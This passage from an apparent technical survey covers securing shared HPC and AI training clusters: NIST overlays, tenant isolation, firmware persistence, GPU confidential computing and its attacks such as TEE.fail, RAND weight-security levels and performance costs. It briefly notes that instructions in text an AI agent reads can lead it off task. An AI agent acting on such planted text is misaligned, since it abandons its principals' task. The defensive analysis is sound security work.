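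SI-5 is easier to follow. General security alerts often leave out HPC software, so operators should subscribe to their vendors' own channels. Administrators with a SchedMD support contract learned of September's Slurm flaws weeks before everyone else.

### Which attacks would it stop?

| Attack | What the overlay offers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen key | Multi-factor authentication for everyone | Sessions already open |
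| Moving from a public server to staff systems | A separate, restricted path to the management zone | Errors in setting it up |
| Sending jobs to an open Ray dashboard | User connections from outside only through the access zone | The same attack from a neighbouring node |
| Reading what the last job left on a GPU | Clearing accelerators between users | Tenants who share a GPU at the same time |
| Spying through caches or timing | Nothing specific | All of it, unless the site rents or assigns whole nodes |
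| Breaking out of a container | Updates, with allowance for long jobs | Flaws that nobody has patched yet |
| Flipping bits in GPU memory | Nothing specific | Cards with ECC or the IOMMU off, and attacks that get past both |
| Using root on one node to pose as other users | Nothing specific | Forged MUNGE tickets and false user numbers |
| Altering a dataset or checkpoint | File permissions and separate access for each project | Changes by someone with a valid login |
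| Copying RDMA traffic | A private network | Anyone who controls a switch or relaying machine inside |

The overlay works best against the kinds of break-in that have already happened. The intruders of 2020 used stolen keys, which would not have been enough at a centre that also required a second factor, and the path into Fugaku ran between two parts of the system that should have been separate. In the ByteDance case, an intern with a valid login interfered with model training, and the overlay's rules would probably not have covered this because they exempt user-managed files.

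Where the table lists "Nothing specific", a site must still meet the baseline controls that the overlay leaves unchanged. These include IA-3, which requires devices to identify themselves before they connect, SC-12 on managing cryptographic keys and SC-39 on isolating processes from each other. A strict assessor could read IA-3 as requiring every node to prove its identity to the storage servers, while a lenient one could accept an address on a private network. Guo and colleagues recommend assessors who know HPC systems, but an assessor can only enforce what the text supports, and the text doesn't explain how a general rule applies to Lustre or MUNGE.

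Some gaps come from the moderate baseline itself. It leaves out SC-31, the control in NIST's catalogue for analysing covert channels, and the overlay doesn't add it. The baseline does include firmware integrity, under SI-7, but gives no detail on GPUs or network cards.

The overlay's largest limitation, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction, is that a system that supports multi-tenancy may need its own overlay. They say its operators could develop one from theirs. If they mean rented clouds, where strangers share machines, leaving this to operators is reasonable. But the 2024 guide describes compute nodes in general as shared by several users or tenants, and lists the exploitation of that sharing as a major threat. By that description, most HPC clusters may need a separate overlay, which NIST has not written.

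### The TOSS 4 standard

The overlay describes what a site should achieve but rarely specifies which setting to change. In the United States, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes that kind of detail for individual products in Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). Each STIG lists settings and ways to verify them, and a program can check a machine against much of the list.

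Most STIGs are for desktops and ordinary servers, and some of their settings would break or slow a cluster. The exception is the STIG for TOSS 4, a version of Linux that the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories build for their supercomputers. The three laboratories worked on the STIG with DISA, which released it in 2022.

This gives an administrator a configuration that people who run large clusters have accepted, which the overlay can't provide. But it covers one operating system, not the scheduler, the parallel file system or the way tenants share GPUs. A site with another version of Linux can use its settings, but the automatic checks may need changes. In 2024 Guo and colleagues were still calling for a broader set of STIGs for the different parts of a cluster.

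### NIST's plans for AI systems

NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, but this work has moved more slowly. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change did not affect earlier documents.

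The project covers five uses. Four are for organisations that use AI, through chatbots, predictive models, single agents or groups of agents. The fifth is for AI developers and would matter most to a training cluster. It may draw on NIST's existing guidance for secure software development and for limiting the misuse of powerful models (NIST, 2025).

An outline from NIST (2026) shows how the AI overlays would fit with the HPC overlay, SP 800-234. The AI overlays assume that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, and add controls for risks specific to AI. A laboratory could then use SP 800-234 for the cluster and an AI overlay for the models it trains there. The outline's examples include SC-7(10), on preventing data from leaving a system without permission. This control is directly relevant to the theft of model weights, but the HPC overlay doesn't contain it. The longer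 list of candidate controls includes SR-4, on recording where components and data come from.

The outline covers only predictive AI, however, and its two examples are a system that forecasts when machines need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Neither has much in common with training a large model on thousands of GPUs.

NIST aimed to publish a first full draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. The outline was still the latest document available when NIST updated the project's web page on 20 October. NIST hoped to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources, but that now looks optimistic.

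SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, first released in draft on 27 July 2026, is the document that deals most directly with AI clusters. It compares AI data centres with the HPC systems in the two earlier publications and covers several threats missing from the overlay, including side channels between tenants, GPUs split between several customers, and Rowhammer.

Guo and Tomlinson also describe attacks on firmware, the software that starts a machine. A customer who rents a whole machine may be able to alter its firmware, and the change can survive a new operating system and even a new disk. Rebooting the node between customers, one of the 2024 recommendations, would not remove the change, so a provider would need hardware that verifies the firmware before it runs.

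The two documents conflict on some points. The overlay accepts unencrypted traffic inside the cluster and gives compute nodes the lowest priority for logging. Guo and Tomlinson want end-to-end encryption for sensitive training data, automatic logging wherever a system touches that data, and "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must keep proving its identity. They also want logging that doesn't reduce computing speed, but don't explain how to achieve both. The difference is partly justified, because a company with a model worth billions can afford more protection than a university. But Yang Guo is the lead author of both documents, and an operator who runs simulations and AI training on one cluster would have to choose between them.

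SP 800-239 contains no controls yet. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines, which would fill the gaps if they set requirements to address the threats it lists. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

### Who has to follow these documents

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | For whom it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-223, architecture and threats | Final since February 2024 | Nobody; it is a conceptual guide |
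| SP 800-234, HPC overlay | Final since May 2026 | US agencies that choose it as the way to meet their baseline, and others by contract |
| TOSS 4 STIG | Published in 2022 | Defense Department systems that run TOSS 4 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Outline of one volume | Nobody yet |
| SP 800-239, AI data centres | First draft | Nobody yet |

Federal law requires US government agencies to protect their systems with NIST's controls, whether or not they use the HPC overlay. The overlay mainly gives them a documented reason to depart from the standard controls. For example, if an auditor asks why an agency's computing centre doesn't scan its file system for viruses, the centre's head can cite NIST's text.

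The rules apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve. Staff from Los Alamos and Sandia helped write the overlay, but the classified machines at those laboratories follow other rules. The Defense Department's requirement to use STIGs doesn't directly apply to them either, because the laboratories work for the Department of Energy.

Universities, companies and foreign centres can use the overlay voluntarily, but voluntary NIST documents often become obligations. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, and expects that SP 800-239 may end up in contracts too. It advises companies to ask NIST for flexibility while the text can still change. Wiley's clients are among the companies that would have to comply, but its account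 of how NIST documents become binding is hard to dispute. Patient records or controlled government data can bring a university cluster under similar rules, even when the cluster's funder sets none.

There is little evidence so far of what operators think of the overlay. Guo and Tomlinson write that the HPC community has received it well, but Guo led the work on it. Ian Czarnezki, who runs research computing at the University of Arkansas and helped write the overlay, praised NIST's leadership and said he was eager to see feedback on the draft, according to the university's *Czarnezki Helps Develop Security Guidance for High-Performance Computing Systems*.

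Two weeks after the final version came out, Matt Brown, who heads the security firm ShorePoint, said that proper guidance for such systems "remains limited". His colleague Ian Lee, another co-author of the overlay, said in the same announcement (ShorePoint, 2026) that HPC systems had often relied on physical isolation and trusted users, and that operators were reconsidering this as they connected the machines to outside systems. ShorePoint sells security services to government agencies, so it benefits if they think they need more help. None of these statements includes an example of a site that has put the overlay into practice or an account of how much work it took.

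The federal laboratories and agencies whose staff wrote the text should find it easiest to adopt early, since it largely describes what such centres already do. Their experience would therefore be a poor guide for a new GPU cloud, which serves paying customers it does not know, lacks a long-standing security team and is expected to write its own overlay.

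## What stronger ways of separating tenants exist?

The stronger designs differ mainly in which parts of the machine must be trusted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs a traditional cluster and relies on the Linux kernel of every node. Providers who rent out whole machines can't rely on the kernel, because the customer controls it, so they enforce the separation between tenants in separate hardware. Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data from the provider as well as from other tenants.

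### A personal cluster for every user

Prout and colleagues want each of Lincoln Laboratory's users to feel like the only person on the supercomputer. They mostly achieve this with ordinary Linux and Slurm settings, a few kernel patches and their own firewall.

The laboratory uses a standard kernel option to hide each user's processes from other users. This meant its systems were already protected from CVE-2020-27746, a Slurm flaw that exposed secrets through the process list. Support staff who need to find out whose program is overloading a node can join a group whose members can still see all processes.

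Slurm at the laboratory gives each node to one user at a time, so only that user's other jobs can use the processors a job leaves free. This suits someone with thousands of small calculations, but a user with one small job still occupies a whole node. Because users no longer share nodes, one user can't insert packets into the RDMA connections of another's job, time its memory traffic from the next GPU or crash it by using up the node's memory.

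The laboratory also limits how users can share files. Root owns every home directory, so users can't open theirs to others. The kernel patches stop users from opening a file to everybody or to a group they don't belong to. Users can share data only through project groups, each with a "data steward" who approves its members. Some users find this bureaucratic, but a mistyped command can no longer expose a dataset to the whole cluster.

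Ordinary firewalls filter traffic by machine and by port, a number that identifies a service. They are little use for a program that a researcher has just written. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, proposed filtering by user instead. When a program tries to connect to another node, the receiving node queries the sending node for the program's owner and looks up the owner of the receiving program. It allows the connection if the owners are the same, or if the receiving program's owner has opened the program to a project group that includes the other user.

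This firewall stops other tenants from connecting to a Ray dashboard that a tenant has started without a login. It also controls most RDMA traffic, since programs usually set up RDMA over an ordinary connection, but it misses programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager. Prout and colleagues list two other remaining leaks, through file names in shared temporary directories and through a type of Linux socket that has no file permissions.

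Each GPU is assigned to one user at a time. Only that user can open its device file, and when the job ends, a script clears the GPU using the manufacturer's procedure.

Prout and colleagues mostly claim, fairly, that their design reduces accidental leaks and limits the damage from badly behaved programs. It is weaker against an attacker with root on a node, who could answer the firewall's identity query with any user's name and impersonate that user to the storage servers.

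### Identity checks at Isambard

*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol applied zero trust, which checks identity repeatedly, to two national machines, Isambard-AI (5,448 Nvidia GPUs) and the smaller Isambard 3. Users expect the full speed of the hardware, so the team could not simply put each tenant in a virtual machine and concentrated on identity instead.

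To log in, a researcher runs a small program on their laptop, which opens a web page where they sign in through their university. The system checks that they belong to a current project, then signs their public key to produce a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists a separate Linux account for each of their projects, so a program running for one project normally can't read another project's private files.

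On Isambard, a copied key stops working when its certificate expires, and the thief needs the owner's university login to get a new one. This would have made the private keys stolen at Fugaku much less useful. A researcher who leaves the university loses access because the university sign-in fails.

Isambard's administrators use a different identity service, log in with a hardware key and reach the machines over a separate network. No single account controls every service. People outside the Isambard team can cut off a suspicious user or close the entrance to everyone without waiting for the team, and an outside security company monitors the logs round the clock. Isambard keeps the logs in their own security zone, which it adds to NIST's zones.

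Alam and colleagues had the system working in under six months, partly because they had little old equipment to carry over. Their largest reported test was a workshop where 45 people ran notebooks at once, which is small for a national machine. Access also depends on several commercial services, including a public cloud, so an outage at one of them could lock researchers out while the supercomputer itself is running normally.

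The bigger limitation is inside the cluster. NIST's zero trust principles call for securing all communication, wherever on the network it takes place, but Alam and colleagues acknowledge that encryption is not yet common in fast networks and parallel file systems. In 2024 they were still working on encryption and on separating tenants within the cluster.

Work on separating Isambard-AI's tenants has since extended to the fast network. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) explains that Kubernetes' rules for separating tenants' traffic cover ordinary network traffic but not RDMA. Without changes, containers on the same node share its Slingshot devices. The fix controls access to a virtual network using the container's network namespace, a label that the node's kernel assigns from outside. Root inside the container can't change this label, though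 it can change its user number. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* reported in 2025 that a similar integration added very little overhead. Both approaches rely on the node's kernel, so they don't stop an attacker who has escaped the container and become root on the host.

Checking identity also does little against someone who takes over a legitimate session. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents. An agent may have a valid identity and only the permissions it needs, but instructions in text it reads can lead it away from its task.

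### Whole machines and separate network processors

A provider that rents out whole machines rules out many of the attacks on GPUs and containers, because there is no other tenant on the machine to spy on or damage. The customer still shares the networks, the storage and the provider's management systems outside the machine with other tenants.

A customer with root access may be able to reconfigure the machine's network cards. If those cards enforce the separation between tenants, the customer could remove it. Some providers therefore use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. The provider's software runs on the DPU, and the customer's machine has access only to the network connection the provider gives it.

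Nvidia says that cloud providers already use its BlueField DPUs in this way on the ordinary network, which connects users to the cluster. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) explains in detail how to set up whole machines with BlueField-3. The fast network between GPUs has been harder to protect because software on the host traditionally configures its network cards.

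Nvidia has designed BlueField Astra for its Vera Rubin machines, which it announced in January 2026. A BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to each of the cards on the fast network and configures them itself. The provider sends its rules to the DPU through a separate port, and the cards enforce them in hardware. Customers can use the cards to move data at full speed but can't see or change the settings.

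If this works as described, it would also strengthen Lustre's node maps. A DPU that fixes each machine's address would prevent one tenant from taking another's, as long as the DPU covers the network that carries the storage traffic.

The only evidence for Astra so far is Nvidia's own description. The DPU also becomes the most valuable target in the machine, because it controls every connection and has access to the provider's network. Its software needs patching, and a flaw that a customer could reach from the host would break the separation on every machine running the same version.

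### What a tenant can leave behind

The lasting firmware changes that Guo and Tomlinson warn about could be in many parts of a rented server. The GPUs, network cards and drives all have their own firmware, in addition to the program that starts the main processor.

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators restart or reinstall a node, is a particular concern. Malware on the BMC could restart or reinstall the node when the next customer is using it, and antivirus software on the server would not detect the malware.

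In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that a provider's cleaning can miss such a change. Its researchers rented a whole server in IBM's cloud, made a harmless alteration to the BMC's firmware and added an extra BMC account. After returning the server, they rented it again and found that IBM had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM then began rewriting the BMC firmware before giving a server to a new customer, and rated the problem as low severity. Eclypsium rightly thought it much more serious, because a real attacker could have left a permanent way into later customers' machines.

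A newer flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let attackers bypass the login on BMCs running AMI's MegaRAC software, which several server makers use. They could do this over the management network or from the server itself. The second route matters most for rented machines, because the customer already has root access to the server. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

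Between customers, the provider should block the host's access to the baseboard management controller (BMC), rewrite whatever firmware it can, and use hardware that only starts firmware signed by its maker. The provider also has to prevent customers from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, because the maker's signature on it may still be valid.

A new customer can't tell from inside the machine whether the provider has done all this. University clusters face less risk because their users don't have root, but someone who gained root through a kernel flaw could leave the same kind of trace. Reinstalling the affected nodes would not be enough after such a break-in.

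### Keeping data from the provider

Confidential computing starts with a CPU feature, called TDX on Intel processors and SEV-SNP on AMD processors. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that the host's operating system cannot access, so the provider can start and stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read its contents.

Nvidia extended this to GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the system operates, since Nvidia publishes little about it. Suppose a customer wants to load a model's weights:

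1. The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on a set of secret keys.
2. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a part of the host's memory that anyone on the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
4. Calculations take place there on unencrypted data. Results return by the same route.

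A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected region. It also hides most of the GPU's registers, the small stores that hold its settings and status. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million register addresses from the host. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia does not document what these registers contain, so the researchers could not say whether exposing them is dangerous.

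This protects against someone with root on the host, whether a malicious employee or an attacker who escaped from a container, and against a device that records traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Nvidia switches off precise timers and profiling tools in this mode to prevent data leaks, which makes it harder for customers to find out why a job is slow.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues also found gaps. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU but not the surrounding information, such as which command is next in the queue. Someone on the host could follow the GPU's activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time that some transfers take reveals their size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

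None of these gaps exposed the weights or the prompts themselves. The researchers reported all of them to Nvidia and recommend encrypting the surrounding information too. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, carries most of the sensitive data, but they could not examine it in the same way because much of it is closed-source.

The design isn't meant to stop a provider from switching the machine off. It also doesn't help if a flaw in the customer's own software lets an attacker into the virtual machine, where the data is unencrypted. It doesn't protect checkpoints once a job writes them to shared storage, so the customer has to encrypt them first and keep the key somewhere safe.

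### How a GPU proves what it is running

A dishonest provider could claim to use confidential computing but not turn it on. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is running, and the customer checks the report before sending any data.

Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this key and its firmware, and uses the second key to sign the reports. A chain of five certificates links that signature to Nvidia. The customer's software checks the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

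The report has room for 64 measurements, which are hashes of items such as the firmware and its configuration. The software compares them with the values that Nvidia publishes for the same versions. If any of them differs, the software concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. The CPU produces a similar report about the virtual machine.

This also addresses part of the firmware problem, since a customer can detect altered GPU firmware without relying on the provider to clean it. The measurements prove only that the software is the version Nvidia expects, not that it is free of flaws. The customer also has to trust Nvidia, and either Intel or AMD, to protect their signing keys and run their checking services honestly.

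### Several GPUs at once

Large models need several GPUs, and Nvidia's protection of the links between them has changed a lot from one generation to the next.

| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU memory | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Closed to the host, but not encrypted | Not encrypted over NVLink |
| Blackwell (B100, B200) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted over NVLink within one machine |
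| Rubin (NVL72) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted across a rack of 72 GPUs |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode allows several, but Nvidia leaves the traffic between them unencrypted for speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the alternative of sending the data through the host in encrypted form. The H100 also does not encrypt its memory, but this matters less because the memory is in the same package as the processor, and an attacker would have to open the package to tap it.

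NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs close both gaps. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on eight B200s with encrypted links. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They measured only the effect on speed and assumed the protection works, so their results are not evidence that it does.

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that work as one machine. Nvidia calls it the first confidential computing system to cover a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection inside the rack.

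A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, far more than a rack holds. Data that leaves the protected machines travels by RDMA, but a network card normally can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the software has to copy and encrypt the data first. This defeats much of the purpose of RDMA. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this but expect it to be a harder problem than the links inside a machine.

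Trusted I/O, which Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all developing, would let an approved device read and write private memory directly over an encrypted link. Linux gained its first support for encrypting these links in February 2026. At that point, Nvidia's driver still used the slower route through the host's memory on both Hopper and Blackwell. For now, confidential computing suits a customer who runs a finished model on a few GPUs much better than one who trains a large model on a whole cluster.

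### Attacks on the hardware's promises

When TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and its memory can't read it directly but can recognise repeated values, which can reveal a secret key.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on current servers with DDR5 memory, using a device that fits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. The device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, both of which a provider has by definition.

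Researchers extracted the key used to certify a server's reports from an Intel server that had passed all of Intel's checks. With that key, they could sign a report identifying any computer as a genuine confidential machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, a notebook service and a front end for a language model, accepted it while the AI work ran with no protection.

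The attack worked without breaking the GPU's own keys. It seems to have succeeded because only the CPU's report, which was now worthless, tied the GPU's report firmly to the machine that presented it. Controlling physical access to a customer's own server is therefore not enough to protect that customer, because an attacker who extracts a key from one machine can use it to make fake machines elsewhere pass as genuine.

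Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These processors have a feature meant to stop software from carrying out this kind of attack, but it does not protect against someone recording the memory traffic.

Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this type. Researchers had carried out two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on older processors with DDR4 memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so the attack will probably remain possible as long as these servers are in use.

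Users can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors they know are in a secure building, and some services have started doing this. But this means trusting the building's owner again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. That may be acceptable with a large cloud company that guards its data centers and has a reputation to lose, but it is a poor basis for renting GPUs from strangers on an online marketplace.

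A provider can also recover a user's prompt without touching the hardware. In another attack from 2026, the host recorded which parts of memory a virtual machine under TDX used while it split text into tokens, and a single recording was enough to recover the prompt. The same research recommends hiding the pattern of memory accesses in software, but only as a short-term measure.

Despite these attacks, confidential computing makes it much harder for a curious administrator to snoop, and it stops an outsider who has taken over only the host's software from simply copying the weights. It is not yet a reliable way to keep a customer's secrets from a determined provider.

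### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection an AI developer needs depends on who might want its models. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company of one of the co-authors, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) matches a class of attacker:

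| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
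| SL5 | The same kind of agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

An SL1 budget would cover the parts for the TEE.fail device but not the knowledge needed to build and use it, so budgets are only a rough guide to what an attacker can do.

Good practice on a cluster, such as a second factor for logins, prompt patching and no open dashboards, should stop most attackers in the first two classes. SL3 is harder to reach because the attackers it covers include insiders. On a typical training cluster, everyone on the team can read the checkpoints because their jobs need them. Lincoln Laboratory's rules keep other projects out, but they don't stop a team member who can load the weights for testing from copying them. A developer aiming for SL3 needs to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights.

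At SL4, attackers can find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about, so installing every patch no longer keeps them out. One such flaw in the kernel could defeat either Lincoln Laboratory's design or Isambard's. Separate hardware such as DPUs removes this single point of failure, unless the attacker also knows of a flaw in that hardware.

SL5 adds attackers who can recruit staff, tamper with equipment before delivery or get into the building. Confidential computing offers little assurance against them, because Intel excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The NIST overlay for HPC systems uses a moderate baseline and was not designed for such attackers.

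*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has started to turn the highest level into requirements. Like the HPC overlay, it builds on SP 800-53. Its first version has 43 controls for systems that should reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan, so a developer who rents space in an existing shared data centre would find many of the controls hard to add later.

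One simple measure for the upper levels is to physically limit how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, which works even if an attacker gets inside. A 140 GB model would take under four minutes to copy out at 5 gigabits per second, roughly the rate implied by the claimed theft from Tianjin. At one megabit per second it would take 13 days, which gives the defenders a real chance to notice. The limit would be unworkable on a normal research cluster, whose users constantly move large datasets in and results out.

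In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies will not reach this level on their own, because they bear only part of the harm if a state steals or sabotages a model. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. The argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not show that a government programme would work well.

Separating tenants also protects only what is on the cluster. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods behind a model and identifies 44 ways to steal them. The methods themselves are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

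## What do the controls cost in performance, and when is the cost acceptable?

Most controls slow a cluster by less than a tenth if administrators set them up well, but a few can slow it by a third or more if set up poorly. The slowdown also depends on the jobs, so a control that barely slows one cluster can make another nearly useless.

### Error correction and processor fixes

In 2025 Lin and colleagues measured the performance impact of ECC on the RTX A6000, the workstation card they had attacked with Rowhammer. ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% in standard tests of inference (running a trained model) and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. They reported that it also took up 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB of 48 GB.

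The lost memory matters most to users whose models nearly filled the card. A model that needs 40 GB still fits, but the owner of one that needs 46 GB now has to shrink it or find a second card. An average slowdown doesn't include that. These figures don't apply to server GPUs, which have a different type of memory.

The best-known processor fixes date from 2018 and address Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let programs read memory that should have been closed to them. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) compares the run times of chemistry, molecular dynamics and other programs before and after the updates. Real applications ran 2 to 3% slower on one node and 5 to 11% slower across several. Some individual functions lost up to 74% of their performance, although most measurements barely changed. Jobs on several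 nodes probably slowed more because sending messages takes extra calls into the kernel, which the fixes made slower.

*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also found that the mitigations caused significant slowdowns on both synthetic tests and realistic work. The slowdowns were hard to avoid even on dedicated systems, where security matters less.

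The 2018 percentages are a poor guide to a machine bought today, because newer processors have some of the fixes built into the hardware. The method Simakov and colleagues used is still useful. They ran the same programs before and after the change with a module of the monitoring tool XDMoD, and any centre can do this with its next update.

### Encrypting files and network traffic

Encrypting stored files should take little processor time. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a current Intel server processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB per second. At that speed, it could decrypt all 63 TB of the Apertus training text in about 75 minutes, compared with three months for the training itself. Programs that open huge numbers of small files may slow down more, as they did in Buisson's tests of Lustre with Kerberos.

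The fast network is much harder to encrypt. Each node in the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup describes can send 3.2 terabits, or 400 GB, per second. At 13.9 GB per second per core, encrypting that traffic in software would fully occupy 29 cores, and decrypting incoming traffic would take another 29, so network cards have to do the encryption.

### Scanning and logging

A site that read all of a 10-petabyte file system once a month, which takes 28 hours at 100 GB per second, would use 3.9% of its storage bandwidth. A slower scan would use less bandwidth at a time but the same total. Listing directories may be a bigger problem than bandwidth. Guo and colleagues note that listing a directory with millions of files can overload a parallel file system, and a scanner has to list every directory.

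Logs use little bandwidth by comparison. If each of the 2,688 nodes in the largest part of Alps wrote 10 kB of log entries per second, they would produce about 2.3 TB a day. The storage can easily handle that, but somebody has to keep and search the logs.

Monitoring programs can still slow a large job badly by interrupting it. If a program pauses each node for a millisecond every ten seconds, a single node loses 0.01% of its time, too little for most benchmarks to detect. But a simulation on 1,000 nodes that exchange results every millisecond has to wait for whichever node has paused. If the pauses fall at different moments, there are 100 every second, and the simulation loses up to 10% of its time. Administrators can avoid most of this by making all nodes pause at once or by reserving a processor core for the monitoring. AI training should slow down much less, because its steps often take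 seconds.

### Confidential computing on one GPU

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell-generation data-centre GPU, at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from encrypted communication between the processor and the GPU.

Part of the delay comes from sending commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that telling a B200 to start a routine took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model can need well over a hundred such commands for each step, in which it produces one token for every request it is serving. In a test program that sent 181 commands one at a time, a step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. Recording the sequence so that a single command could replay it cut the times to 2.5 and 2.6 milliseconds.

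The remaining slowdown comes mostly from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. A model with 8 billion weights lost 34 to 39% of its throughput (tokens produced per second) on an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular serving program.

A patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread removes most of this loss. With the patch, a 72-billion-weight model lost at most 0.6% with up to 32 requests at once. Across ten combinations of question and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%. The comparison slightly overstates the patch's benefit, because a larger model spends longer calculating in each step, so the delay would have slowed it less even without the patch.

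Yin and Wang found a simpler partial fix in vLLM, another serving program. With default settings, vLLM lost about 21% of its performance in confidential mode on a B300. Turning off the feature that overlaps one step with the next brought the confidential and ordinary versions to within about 1% of each other. But turning it off also slows an ordinary GPU, so the confidential server was still 9% slower than the best ordinary one. A seller would probably quote the 1% figure, which leaves out that slowdown.

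The relative slowdown is larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the calculations but not the encrypted communication. vLLM lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Under light use, spare time between requests absorbs most of the overhead. The B300 lost only 1.1% when requests arrived at a fixed, modest rate.

Other measurements fall within this range. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported performance losses below 10% for a model with 7 billion weights on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the losses shrank as batches and questions grew. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the delay between tokens on Blackwell GPUs grew by about 1% with well-adapted software. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% on a busy server and more than doubled on a quiet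 one.

### Training on several GPUs

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and better software removes less of the delay. Asad and Grunseid trained a model of 41 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs in one machine. Each step took 13.95 seconds normally and 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, which cut throughput by 12%. Throughput fell by 10% for a second model of similar size.

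The first model lost 19% when it calculated with 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to shorter calculations, which make communication a larger share of each step. That explanation is doubtful, because even without confidential mode the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit step.

Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on new data). Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, lost 21% of its throughput on eight B300s, and a 31-billion-weight model lost 18% on eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the losses were 30% and 32%. The GPUs calculate less in each LoRA step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of its time.

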